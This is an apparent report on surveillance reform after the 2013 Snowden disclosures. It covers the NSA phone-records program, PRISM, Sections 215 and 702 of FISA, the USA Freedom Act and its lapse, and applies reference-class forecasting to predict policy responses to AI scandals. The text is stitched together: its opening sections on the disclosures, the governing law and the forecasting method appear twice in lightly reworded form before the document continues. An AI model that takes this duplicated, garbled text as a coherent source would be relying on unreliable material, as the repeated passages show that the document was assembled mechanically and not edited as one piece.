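# What surveillance reform after 2013 predicts about policy responses to AI scandals

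## What was disclosed in 2013, and how one episode can inform a forecast

On 5 June 2013 the British newspaper *The Guardian* published a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to give records of its customers' calls to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. Edward Snowden, who had copied classified documents while working for NSA contractors, leaked the order. Over the following months, newspapers in the United States, Germany, France and Brazil also used his documents to report surveillance on a scale that few outsiders had suspected. Congress, courts, European governments and technology companies then tried to limit this surveillance, with very uneven results. Their record is obvious evidence to use in predicting what governments will do after a comparable revelation about artificial intelligence, but interpreting it takes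 some knowledge of US surveillance law and some care about how much a single episode can prove.

### What the documents described

The Verizon order ran from 25 April to 19 July 2013. It covered every call within the United States and every call between the United States and abroad, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Verizon had to deliver the records daily. The government asked for metadata, meaning data about a communication, in this case which number called which, when, and for how long. It did not ask for the content of the calls or the names of subscribers. A large collection of metadata can still reveal private matters. If someone calls a cancer clinic, then a sister, then a lawyer who drafts wills, the records suggest that someone in the family may be seriously ill.

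This was one order in a long series. The *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan executive-branch agency whose members had access to classified files. The board found that the NSA began collecting phone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority alone, and continued from May 2006 under court orders that came up for renewal about every ninety days. The NSA kept the records for five years.

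Before an analyst could search the records for a phone number, one of twenty-two designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then pull up every number in contact with that "seed" number (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third). If each number had been in touch with 100 others, and none of the contacts overlapped, one seed would lead to 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third.

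On 6 June, according to KQED's *PRISM Scandal* (2013), *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* reported a second program, PRISM, which concerned internet companies. The leaked slides named nine: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, YouTube, Skype, AOL and Apple. Illinois Public Media listed the year each had joined, from Microsoft in 2007 to Apple in 2012. According to the first stories, the NSA was tapping the companies' servers directly. Several companies denied any part in the program within hours, and ABA Journal's *US also collects Internet data* quoted an Apple spokesperson who had "never heard of" it. The law behind PRISM explains at least part of the dispute. It lets the government order a company to help collect the communications of chosen accounts, which is far from giving the NSA open access to its servers, and a company could obey such orders without hearing the NSA's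 name for the program.

PRISM collected messages that companies had stored. A companion program, "upstream" collection, took data in transit from the cables and switches of US telecommunications firms. Britain's signals agency, GCHQ, ran a similar program, Tempora, on the fiber-optic cables that land in the United Kingdom. It kept the content of the traffic for three days and the metadata for thirty. Later stories described the bugging of European Union offices and reported that a German intelligence service had passed 500 million metadata records to the NSA in one month.

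The leaks also largely determined which programs the US government would discuss. It declassified a good deal after June 2013, but the oversight board noticed that these releases dealt almost exclusively with programs that had already leaked. The debate mostly left out programs that newspapers had not reported.

### The law that governed the programs

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after revelations in the Watergate era that federal agencies had violated Americans' privacy on a wide scale. Until then, presidents had ordered national security wiretaps on their own authority. FISA required them to get approval from a special court, the FISA Court, which now has eleven federal judges selected by the Chief Justice. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024) explains that, for an ordinary order, the government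 must show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the phone line or account to be monitored.

The judges work mostly in secret and normally hear only the government's side. Former judges told the oversight board that they had been comfortable with this for individual requests, but thought that hearing opposing arguments would have improved their decisions on whole programs, which the government first brought to the court in 2004.

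Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the antiterrorism law of 2001, is one of the two provisions that matter most for the 2013 disclosures. It let the FBI demand records from a business if they were relevant to an investigation. For example, the FBI could demand a hotel's register for the nights when a suspect stayed there. In 2006, the FISA Court agreed that the same words covered nearly every call record that certain phone companies produced. The court issued no opinion explaining that reading until August 2013, after the collection of call records had leaked.

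Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, allows the government to collect the content of foreigners' emails, messages and calls while they are abroad. The collection takes place inside the United States, and US companies must help. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence draw up a certification, which sets out the rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what is collected. The FISA Court reviews those rules and can approve them for up to a year, but it does not approve individual targets, so one approval covers a great many people. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites official statistics estimating that US intelligence agencies had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025.

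The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but messages they send to targets still end up in its database. Officials call this incidental collection. They can search the database for a particular American's messages without a judge's approval. Critics have wanted a warrant requirement for these searches for over a decade.

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents revised, is separate from FISA and governs most of what the NSA collects overseas. Emptywheel's *The Blind Spots Brennan Center's EO 12333 Report* (2016) quotes the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, as writing that these operations make up the majority of the NSA's surveillance and have "largely escaped public scrutiny". The order's reach limits what any reform of FISA can do, since Congress could tighten Section 702 and leave collection under the order untouched.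 Substitution, in which an agency reaches the same end by a route that a reform did not cover, is possible under nearly every measure that followed 2013.

Congress attached sunsets to both Section 215 and Section 702. A sunset is a date on which a legal power expires unless the legislature renews it, and is meant to force a fresh vote. In practice legislators often renew with little debate. While the phone program ran in secret, for example, Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 215 without amending it. A power can also remain partly usable after it expires. When the broader Section 215 power lapsed in 2020, it remained available for older investigations, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Categories of FISA*. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because existing court approvals stay in force until they run out, as the Congressional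 Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Congress had still not restored Section 702 by early December.

### Reasoning from a class of past cases

Reference-class forecasting is one way to start estimating how likely a new scandal is to produce a law, and how likely that law is to hold. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on why people underestimate how long their own projects will take. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned it into a routine for large construction projects. The forecaster first chooses a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and then finds the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate for what is special about the new case. The order matters because people who begin with the details of their own case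 tend to talk themselves into an answer.

Suppose a restaurant is about to open, and we want to know whether it will still be in business in five years. Of 200 restaurants that opened across the city in an earlier year, 80 lasted that long, a base rate of 40 percent. But ten of those 200 opened on the same street as the new one, and seven of them survived, a rate of 70 percent. The numbers are invented, but both rates are calculated correctly, and they support quite different forecasts.

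## What was disclosed in 2013, and how one episode can inform a forecast

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give records of its customers' calls to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. The order came from Edward Snowden, who had copied classified documents while working for NSA contractors. Over the following months, newspapers in the United States, Germany, France and Brazil also used his documents to reveal surveillance on a scale that few outsiders had suspected. Congress, courts, European governments and technology companies then tried to limit this surveillance, with very uneven results. Their record is an obvious starting point for predicting how governments will respond to a comparable revelation about artificial intelligence. Interpreting it requires some knowledge of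 US surveillance law and some caution about drawing conclusions from a single episode.

### What the documents described

The Verizon order ran from 25 April to 19 July 2013. It covered every call within the United States and every call between the United States and abroad, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Verizon had to deliver the records daily. The government asked for metadata, meaning data about a communication, such as which number called which, when, and for how long. It did not ask for the content of the calls or the names of subscribers. A large collection of metadata can still reveal private information. For example, a call to a cancer clinic, then one to a sister, then one to a lawyer who drafts wills would reveal most of the caller's situation without the content of the conversations.

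This was one order in a long series. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan executive branch agency whose members had access to classified files, traced the program back to late 2001 in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). It found that the NSA first collected phone records in bulk on the president's authority alone, and from May 2006 under court orders that had to be renewed about every ninety days. The NSA kept the records for five years.

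Before an analyst could search the records, one of twenty-two designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a particular number was linked to terrorism. From that "seed" number, the analyst could pull up every number in contact with it (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second), and every number in contact with the second group (the third). If each number had been in touch with 100 others, and none of the contacts overlapped, one seed would lead to 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third.

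On 6 June, *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* reported a second program, PRISM, which involved internet companies, according to KQED's *PRISM Scandal* (2013). The leaked slides named nine: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, YouTube, Skype, AOL and Apple. Illinois Public Media listed the year each had joined, from Microsoft in 2007 to Apple in 2012. The first stories reported that the NSA was tapping the companies' servers directly. Many of the companies quickly denied taking part, and an Apple spokesperson quoted in ABA Journal's *US also collects Internet data* had "never heard of" the program. The law behind PRISM explains at least part of the dispute. It lets the government order a company to help collect the communications of chosen accounts, which is much narrower than direct access to its servers, and a company could obey such orders without ever hearing the NSA's name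 for the program.

PRISM collected messages that companies held in storage. A companion program, "upstream" collection, took data in transit across the networks of US telecommunications firms, as Timothy Edgar, a former intelligence-agency privacy official, explains in Brookings' *Beyond Snowden*. Britain's signals agency, GCHQ, ran a similar program called Tempora on the fiber-optic cables that land in the United Kingdom, keeping the content of the traffic for three days and the metadata for thirty. Later stories described spying on European Union offices and reported that a German intelligence service had passed 500 million metadata records to the NSA in a single month.

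The leaks also largely determined what the US government would discuss. It declassified a good deal after June 2013, but the oversight board noted that these releases dealt almost exclusively with programs that had already leaked. The debate mostly left out programs that newspapers had not reported.

### The law that governed the programs

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after Watergate-era revelations of widespread privacy violations by the federal government. Until then, presidents had ordered national security wiretaps on their own authority. FISA required approval from a special court, the FISA Court, which now consists of eleven federal judges selected by the Chief Justice. To get an ordinary order, the government must show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the phone line or account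 in question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024).

The judges work mostly in secret and normally hear only the government's side. Former judges told the oversight board that they had been comfortable with this for individual requests, but thought an opposing voice would have improved their decisions on whole programs, which the government first brought to the court in 2004.

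Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the 2001 antiterrorism law, is one of the two provisions that matter most for the 2013 disclosures. It let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation, such as a hotel's register for the nights when a suspect stayed there. In 2006, the FISA Court agreed that the provision also covered nearly all the call records that certain phone companies produced. No judge published an opinion explaining that reading until August 2013, more than seven years later and after the leak.

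Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, allows the government to collect the content of emails, messages and calls of foreigners who are abroad. The collection takes place inside the United States, and US companies are compelled to help. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, which sets the rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what is collected. The FISA Court reviews those rules and can approve them for up to a year, but no judge approves the individual targets. One approval therefore covers many people. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025.

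Section 702 prohibits targeting Americans, but when an American writes to a target, those messages end up in the database too. Officials call this incidental collection. They can search the database for that American's messages without going to a judge, and critics have long wanted to require a warrant for such searches.

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents revised, is separate from FISA and governs most of what the NSA collects overseas. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *The Blind Spots Brennan Center's EO 12333 Report* (2016), the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, wrote that these operations make up the majority of the NSA's surveillance and have "largely escaped public scrutiny". Congress can tighten Section 702 of FISA as much as it likes without changing collection under the order. Nearly every measure that followed 2013 leaves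 open the possibility of substitution, in which an agency reaches the same end by a route that the reform did not cover.

Congress attached sunsets to both Section 215 and Section 702. A sunset is a date on which a legal power expires unless the legislature renews it, and it is meant to force a fresh vote. But legislators can renew a power without changing it. While the phone program ran in secret, Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 215 and left its text alone. Some use of a power can also continue after it expires. When the broader Section 215 power lapsed in 2020, it remained available for older investigations, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Categories of FISA*. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because existing court approvals stay in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact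 of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Congress had still not restored Section 702 by early December.

### Reasoning from a class of past cases

Reference-class forecasting is one way to start estimating how likely a new scandal is to produce a law, and how likely that law is to hold. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on why people underestimate how long their own projects will take, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned it into a routine for large construction projects. The forecaster first chooses a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and finds the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate for what is special about the new case. The order matters because people who begin with the details of their own case tend to convince themselves of an answer.

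In an invented example, the owner of a restaurant that is about to open wonders whether it will still be in business in five years. Of 200 restaurants that opened across the city in some earlier year, 80 lasted that long, a base rate of 40 percent. Ten of the 200 opened on the same street as the new one, and seven of those survived, a base rate of 70 percent. Both rates are calculated correctly, but they support quite different forecasts.

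Seven out of ten is also weak evidence. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to about 89 percent, compared with 33 to 47 percent for the citywide figure. The street may be a good location, or it may be no better than the rest of the city and have had a lucky year. The narrow class resembles the new restaurant more closely, but it gives a less certain forecast.

Cases that share a cause provide even less information. Ten restaurants on one street depend on the same passing trade, so a single roadworks project could put them all out of business. If the outcomes of *n* cases have a pairwise correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. If *r* is 0.5, the ten restaurants provide less information than two independent cases.

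The many reforms that followed Snowden's disclosures all came out of one set of leaks and concerned one small group of agencies, so a success rate calculated from them would look much more reliable than it is. The choice of reference class is also open. FISA itself came out of a surveillance scandal and is still in force after 48 years, so a forecaster who includes the 1970s will start from a higher success rate than one who begins in 2013. Others might prefer to use corporate privacy scandals or industrial accidents.

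A base rate of reform after scandals also means little if the reforms were coming anyway. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), Barack Obama said that he, Congress and the oversight board "would have gotten to the same place" without the leaks. But Edgar, who worked on privacy in Obama's White House, writes that the president's top aides showed little interest in reforming mass surveillance until Snowden forced the matter on them. Edgar's account is more convincing, at least on the phone program, because the program had run for more than eleven years and through those two quiet renewals of Section 215.

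A single episode allows a comparison of different responses to the same scandal. The same leaks reached Congress, the courts, Europe and Silicon Valley in the summer of 2013, and some of the resulting measures took hold while others died. Since the scandal was the same, the explanation must lie in the measures and the institutions. This kind of evidence is better for showing how reforms fail than for estimating the probability that the next one will succeed.

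### Why some shocks lead to laws

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or points to worse harm to come, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and officials learn of it at about the same time as the public. Officials and interest groups therefore have no time to play the problem down before voters hear of it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed a law the year after the spill.

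The Snowden disclosures fit this definition only in part. They were sudden and rare enough, but the harm was spread thinly across almost everybody, and there was no visible damage to film, as there is after an oil spill. The oversight board thought the danger of abuse was real but had seen no evidence that anyone at the NSA was using the phone records to harass or blackmail people. Reformers could point to hardly any identifiable victims.

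Attention alone does not produce a law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that three things must coincide: people in power recognize a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favorable. He called this opportunity a policy window. Windows close quickly, and much depends on what he called policy entrepreneurs, people who already have a proposal and push it when the chance comes. Some windows open without warning, while others open on schedule, when a sunset clause brings a law up for renewal.

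The Option Space, a newsletter, used Kingdon's scheme to ask when disasters lead to international agreements. The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 produced two binding conventions within five months. Radiation had crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the staff and standing to draft treaties. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top rating on the international accident scale but led only to a non-binding action plan. Scientists first warned about damage to the ozone layer in 1974, and industry held off regulation for a decade. By the time researchers found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the chemical maker DuPont had substitutes to sell, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

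The comparison is suggestive, but it uses well-documented, often-cited cases, which favors events that mattered. A proper base rate would also need the shocks that everyone forgot. Kingdon's scheme is easy to fit to a known result, since people can call the politics favorable if a bill passed and unfavorable if it died. Its three conditions help with prediction only if the forecaster rates each of them before knowing the result.

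### Three tests for a reform

Kingdon and Birkland focused mostly on how an issue reaches a decision. A forecast about scandals also needs to cover what happens afterward, because a government can pass a law that changes nothing or one that it later evades. In this report, a reform counts as a lasting constraint only if it passes three tests.

The first test is adoption, meaning that a legislature enacted the measure, a court issued a binding judgment, an executive signed the order, or a company shipped the change. A bill that passes only one chamber does not count, and neither does a recommendation that nobody acts on. Some counts combine full and partial adoption. IAPP cites one by which the government had implemented all 22 of the oversight board's recommendations from 2014 to 2018 "in whole or in part", which does not show how many were implemented fully.

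The second test is whether practice changed. In 2014 Obama signed a directive that gave foreigners some privacy protection in signals intelligence, and by 2015, Edgar reports, every intelligence agency had written or revised its procedures to match. That is good evidence that the agencies adopted the directive, but not that any analyst collected less. Published statistics, court findings and inspectors' reports are better evidence, though interpreting them takes judgment. For example, the phone program that replaced bulk collection still brought in more than 151 million records in 2016, a huge number but far smaller than the billions a day that the NSA had gathered before.

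The third test is survival. A constraint fails it if a later legislature repeals the measure or if the agency gets the same result by another route. Showing the second kind of failure requires evidence that the agency used the other route for the purpose the reform had blocked, because one such route, Executive Order 12333, has been available all along. In a secret field, that evidence may take years to surface or never appear. Newer measures have also had less time to fail. A limit from 2015 has had eleven years and one from 2024 only two, so still being in force in December 2026 is much weaker evidence of survival for the second. Where the files remain classified, the right entry for a reform is often "unknown", and a forecaster who counts the unknowns as successes will get a base rate that is too high.

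## The phone-records program and the USA Freedom Act

The bulk collection of phone records is the best documented of the programs that Snowden disclosed. Two panels with security clearances checked what it had achieved, judges in New York and Washington ruled on it, and the intelligence agencies have published yearly counts for the program that replaced it. Congress responded with the USA Freedom Act of June 2015, which ended bulk collection and gave the NSA a narrower power to get phone records. That power expired in March 2020, but the ban on bulk collection was still in force in late 2026.

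### An amendment to end the program and a bill to keep it

The first attempt came seven weeks after the Verizon story. Two Michigan congressmen, the libertarian Republican Justin Amash and the liberal Democrat John Conyers, proposed an amendment to the annual defense spending bill. It would have stopped the NSA from using the Patriot Act to collect the phone records of people who were not under investigation, according to The Hill's *House rejects effort to curb NSA surveillance powers, 205-217*, and the White House lobbied hard against it at the last minute. The House rejected the amendment by 217 votes to 205 on 24 July 2013.

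The roll call in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution shows that 94 of the 228 Republicans who voted and 111 of the 194 Democrats supported the amendment. It still needed to pass the Senate and be signed by a president who was lobbying against it, so seven more House votes would not by themselves have ended bulk collection, as an organizer of the campaign for the amendment told the newspaper they would have. Still, the leaders of both parties had opposed it and nearly lost, and Section 215 was due to expire in less than two years.

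Dianne Feinstein, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed writing bulk collection of phone records into the statute. Her FISA Improvements Act would have kept the existing limits on searches, required a yearly public count of searches, and set prison terms for officials who misused the data. The committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 4 on 31 October 2013, but it never reached the Senate floor. Two days before the committee vote, Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Jim Sensenbrenner had introduced the USA Freedom Act, which would have ended the program. Sensenbrenner had introduced the Patriot Act in 2001 and thought the agencies had misused it.

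### What the program had achieved

In June 2013 Keith Alexander, the director of the NSA, told Congress that the phone program and Section 702 collection had together helped disrupt more than fifty potential terrorist events. Obama appointed a group of five outsiders to review surveillance more broadly. Its members included Michael Morell, who had just retired as deputy director of the CIA, and Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, so it was hard to dismiss as a panel of activists. In December 2013 the group reported that the phone records had been "not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could have obtained what they needed in time with ordinary orders. It recommended leaving the records with the phone companies or another private body.

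The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was blunter in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Otherwise the records mostly duplicated what the FBI was gathering itself, or reassured officials that a foreign plot had no American connection.

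The board also rejected the FISA Court's reading of Section 215. It objected that the NSA received the records instead of the FBI, that the records concerned no particular investigation, and that companies had to hand over new records every day instead of ones they already held. It also argued that calling every phone record in the country "relevant" removed any limit on the word's meaning. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the legal conclusion and from the recommendation to shut the program down. The majority also advised Congress against merely codifying the existing program, which is essentially what Feinstein's bill would have done.

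The reasonable-suspicion rule, which government lawyers had described as the program's "cornerstone" safeguard, covered only searches of the main database. From 2012, the NSA could copy the results of every approved three-step search into a second database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspicion about the number they searched, and the court's orders did not require a log of those searches. The board estimated that, at 2012's rate of about 300 seed numbers a year, the store would contain records involving more than 120 million phone numbers.

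Obama had acted on part of this six days before the board published its report. He limited searches to two steps from the seed and asked the FISA Court to approve each seed in advance. He left the future of the database to Congress.

### The courts disagree

The lawsuits depended on whether *Smith v. Maryland* applied to the program. In that 1979 case, the Supreme Court allowed police to record, without a warrant, the numbers a robbery suspect dialed, because he had already shared them with the phone company. In *Klayman v. Obama*, on 16 December 2013, Judge Richard Leon in Washington held that a ruling about one suspect's phone did not apply to five years of everybody's call records. He found that the program probably violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and ordered the government to stop collecting two plaintiffs' records, but suspended the order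 so that the government could appeal. Eleven days later, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, Judge William Pauley in New York ruled that *Smith* did apply and dismissed a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court reversed Pauley's decision. It held that Section 215 had never authorized the program, since records of every call could not all be relevant to an investigation, much as the oversight board had argued. It did not decide the constitutional question. The judges did not order the NSA to stop, because the provision was due to expire in twenty-five days and Congress was already debating it.

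An appeals court threw out Leon's order in August 2015 because the plaintiffs used Verizon Wireless and the leaked order named a different Verizon company. In November he issued another for a California lawyer who used the named company, and the appeals court suspended that too. No judge ever kept anybody's records out of the database. But the New York ruling made it much harder to renew Section 215 unchanged, because Congress would have been endorsing a program that an appeals court had just called unlawful. In 2020 another appeals court, hearing Moalin's case, also found that the program had broken the law, but it upheld his conviction.

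### From a failed vote to a lapse

The House passed a version of the USA Freedom Act on 22 May 2014, by 303 votes to 121, after late changes led many privacy groups to withdraw their support. The groups feared that the new wording would still allow the government to ask for the records of a whole region. Leahy's Senate version tightened the wording, and the attorney general and the director of national intelligence endorsed it. On 18 November 2014 the Senate voted 58 to 42 to take it up, two short of the sixty votes it needed. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, argued that the rise of the Islamic State made it the wrong time to weaken surveillance. Rand Paul, also a Republican, voted no because the bill would have extended other Patriot Act powers.

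Reform looked less likely after Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2015 and McConnell proposed renewing Section 215 unchanged until 2020. But the provision would expire on 1 June unless Congress acted, so inaction would now end a power McConnell wanted to keep. The House passed a new version of the USA Freedom Act on 13 May by 338 votes to 88. Early on 23 May the Senate voted 57 to 42 to take it up, three votes short of the 60 needed, and then rejected McConnell's two-month extension by 45 to 54. Paul refused to let the Senate speed up the remaining steps, and the provision lapsed at midnight on 31 May.

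The senators had already voted 77 to 17 that evening to take up the House bill. They rejected McConnell's attempts to amend it, including one to double the changeover period to a year, and passed it on 2 June by 67 to 32. Obama signed it the same day. The law restored Section 215 with new limits, set a new expiry date of December 2019, and gave the NSA 180 days to switch systems. The government asked the FISA Court for permission to resume bulk collection in the meantime. Judge Michael Mosman agreed, ruling that the New York appeals decision did not bind his court. Bulk collection ended on the night of 28 November 2015, almost two and a half years after the first story.

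### How the replacement worked

Under the new system, the phone companies kept the records and the NSA had to request particular ones. The government applied to the FISA Court with a "specific selection term", normally a phone number. It had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to a terrorism investigation, and a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the number was linked to a foreign power, or its agent, engaged in international terrorism. A judge could approve the request for up to 180 days. Each company then searched its own files and sent the NSA records of that number's calls, followed by records of the calls of every number in contact with it. The companies sent records of new calls daily.

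The important change was that the government had to name something specific in each request. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) quotes the definition in a letter to Congress: a term that identifies "a person, account, address, or personal device, or any other specific identifier". A city or an entire phone company does not qualify. Congress did not require the companies to keep records for longer than they already did. Federal rules required them to keep toll billing records for at least eighteen months, while the NSA's old database had kept records for five years.

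Suppose a suspect's phone has been in touch with 75 numbers, the figure the oversight board used in its illustration. The first step brings in those 75. If each of them has 75 other contacts, the second step adds 5,625, and the NSA holds some calling records of about 5,700 people, nearly all of whom have never heard of the suspect. The old rules allowed a third step, which would have added more than 420,000.

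The suspect's friends tend to know one another, so in practice their contacts overlap. If a third of the second-step numbers are repeats, 3,750 remain. Shared lines increase the total. If one of the 75 numbers belongs to a pharmacy that 50,000 customers have called, the second step brings in 55,550 numbers instead of 5,625. Under the old program, the NSA could filter out such "high volume" numbers when it received the records.

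### Outside lawyers, published opinions and company reports

The act also tried to make the FISA Court less one-sided and less secret. It required the presiding judges to designate at least five amici curiae, or "friends of the court". Chin, in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes them as part-time outside lawyers with security clearances whom the court can call on at its discretion. When a case raises a novel or significant question of law, the judge is supposed to appoint one unless the judge finds an appointment "not appropriate". The court named its first five in November 2015. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board pointed out in its *Assessment Report* that its own proposal had been stronger. The act does not guarantee amici a part in every stage of a case or access to all the government's filings.

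The court made four appointments in 2015, all under a clause that lets judges seek help whenever they like, according to official figures quoted in emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018). It appointed Kenneth Cuccinelli, a former attorney general of Virginia, in one case, and he argued that bulk collection could not lawfully resume after the June lapse. Mosman ruled against him. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications and appointed nobody, Law & Crime reported, though in three matters it warned the government that it was considering an appointment. The government withdrew all three requests, according to emptywheel. If so, the prospect of facing an opposing lawyer probably influenced the government that year, even though the court appointed none.

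Amici had a clearer success in 2018, when the FISA Court agreed with them that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data broke the law. Its court of review upheld the decision the next year. But *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a study of the first five years of published decisions, rates the record "mixed at best", partly because judges appointed no amicus in several cases that plainly raised new questions. Since 2024 the court has been able to appoint more than one amicus per case. It also received only 352 applications that year, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*, less than a quarter of the 2017 number.

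Publication of FISA Court opinions has gone better. The director of national intelligence must review every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and release as much of it as possible, or else the attorney general must publish a summary. Congress set no deadline until 2024, when it allowed 180 days. The latest example for ordinary FISA surveillance in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) is an opinion of 28 January 2025, which the government posted that July. The ACLU went to court to obtain opinions from before the act, but in 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear its case.

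The provision on company reporting has produced much less information. The act lets companies publish how many national security demands they receive, but only in bands. The narrowest band is 100 wide and covers a yearly total, so a company with ninety demands reports the same "0–99" as a company with none. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact figures and lost on appeal in 2023.

The statistics that the act requires from the courts are more useful. For 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice counted 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The FISA Court approved all of them, modifying eight. The courts' own administrators count proposals as the government first submits them, before its lawyers revise or withdraw them in response to the judges. By that count, the court received 257 proposals for electronic surveillance or physical searches. It approved 157 as written,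 modified 82, denied fifteen in part and rejected three outright, so nearly four in ten did not go through as proposed. Before the act, the public normally saw only the Justice Department's kind of count, which makes the court look like a rubber stamp.

### Hundreds of millions of records, then none

The transparency reports also showed how much the replacement program collected.

| Year | Targets | Call records received | Records per target |
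|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million | 39.5 million |

Some of these records are duplicates, as FCW, a trade publication on federal technology, noted of the 2018 figure. Even so, the 2018 records involved about 19 million different phone numbers, or 1.7 million per target. That is hundreds of times the 5,700 in the example above, probably largely because of shared lines with enormous numbers of callers. The totals were far below the old program's intake, but they must have surprised many people who had read that Congress had ended bulk collection.

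In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every call record it had received under the act since 2015. Phone companies had sent it records that the court had not authorized, and the agency could not separate them from the lawful ones. The two-step design made such errors worse, because a wrong number at the first step brings in all of that number's contacts at the second. Documents the ACLU later obtained showed another batch of unauthorized records in October 2018. The NSA suspended the program and deleted the data it held, a step ODNI dates to August 2019. The Trump administration still asked Congress that summer to make the legal power permanent.

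The oversight board published its assessment in February 2020. The NSA had spent about $100 million on the program and written fifteen intelligence reports from it. Setzer (2020) recounts in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. In one case, agents looked into a person and took no further action. The other led to the program's only significant investigation. This is a poor return, but the program had repeatedly gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence of what a properly working version could have found.

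### The renewal that failed

Congress had pushed the expiry date back from December 2019 to 15 March 2020 in a short-term funding measure. By then, many Republicans who had defended the FISA Court had stopped trusting it. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general had reported seventeen significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

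On 11 March 2020 the House voted 278 to 136 for a bill that would have abolished the call-records program and renewed the rest of Section 215 until 2023. The Senate did not vote on it in time, and the powers lapsed on 15 March. The next day the Senate passed a 77-day extension, which the House never took up.

When senators returned to the bill in May, Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, proposed an amendment to stop the government from using Section 215 to obtain people's web browsing and search histories. It needed 60 votes and failed by one, 59 to 37. Four senators did not vote, including Patty Murray and Bernie Sanders, who could both have been expected to support it. In late 2020 the director of national intelligence disclosed that one of the 61 orders issued under Section 215 in 2019 had collected records of visits to a US web page from computers in a particular foreign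 country.

Another amendment, to strengthen the role of the amici, passed by 77 to 19, and on 14 May the Senate approved the amended bill by 80 to 16. The House then had to vote on it again. Trump threatened a veto, the Justice Department opposed the bill, and progressive Democrats objected to its lack of protection for browsing records. House leaders withdrew it at the end of May. Negotiations with the Senate failed, and neither the stronger rules for amici nor the rest of the bill was enacted.

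### Section 215 in 2026

The lapse ended the call-records power. A savings clause keeps the Patriot Act version of the rest of Section 215 in force for investigations that began before 15 March 2020, and for offenses that began or occurred before then. In those cases the FBI can still ask the FISA Court for an order to produce any relevant "tangible thing", provided it uses a specific selection term. If the FBI opened an investigation of a terrorist group in 2010 and never closed it, the old power probably applies even to somebody who joined the group last month.

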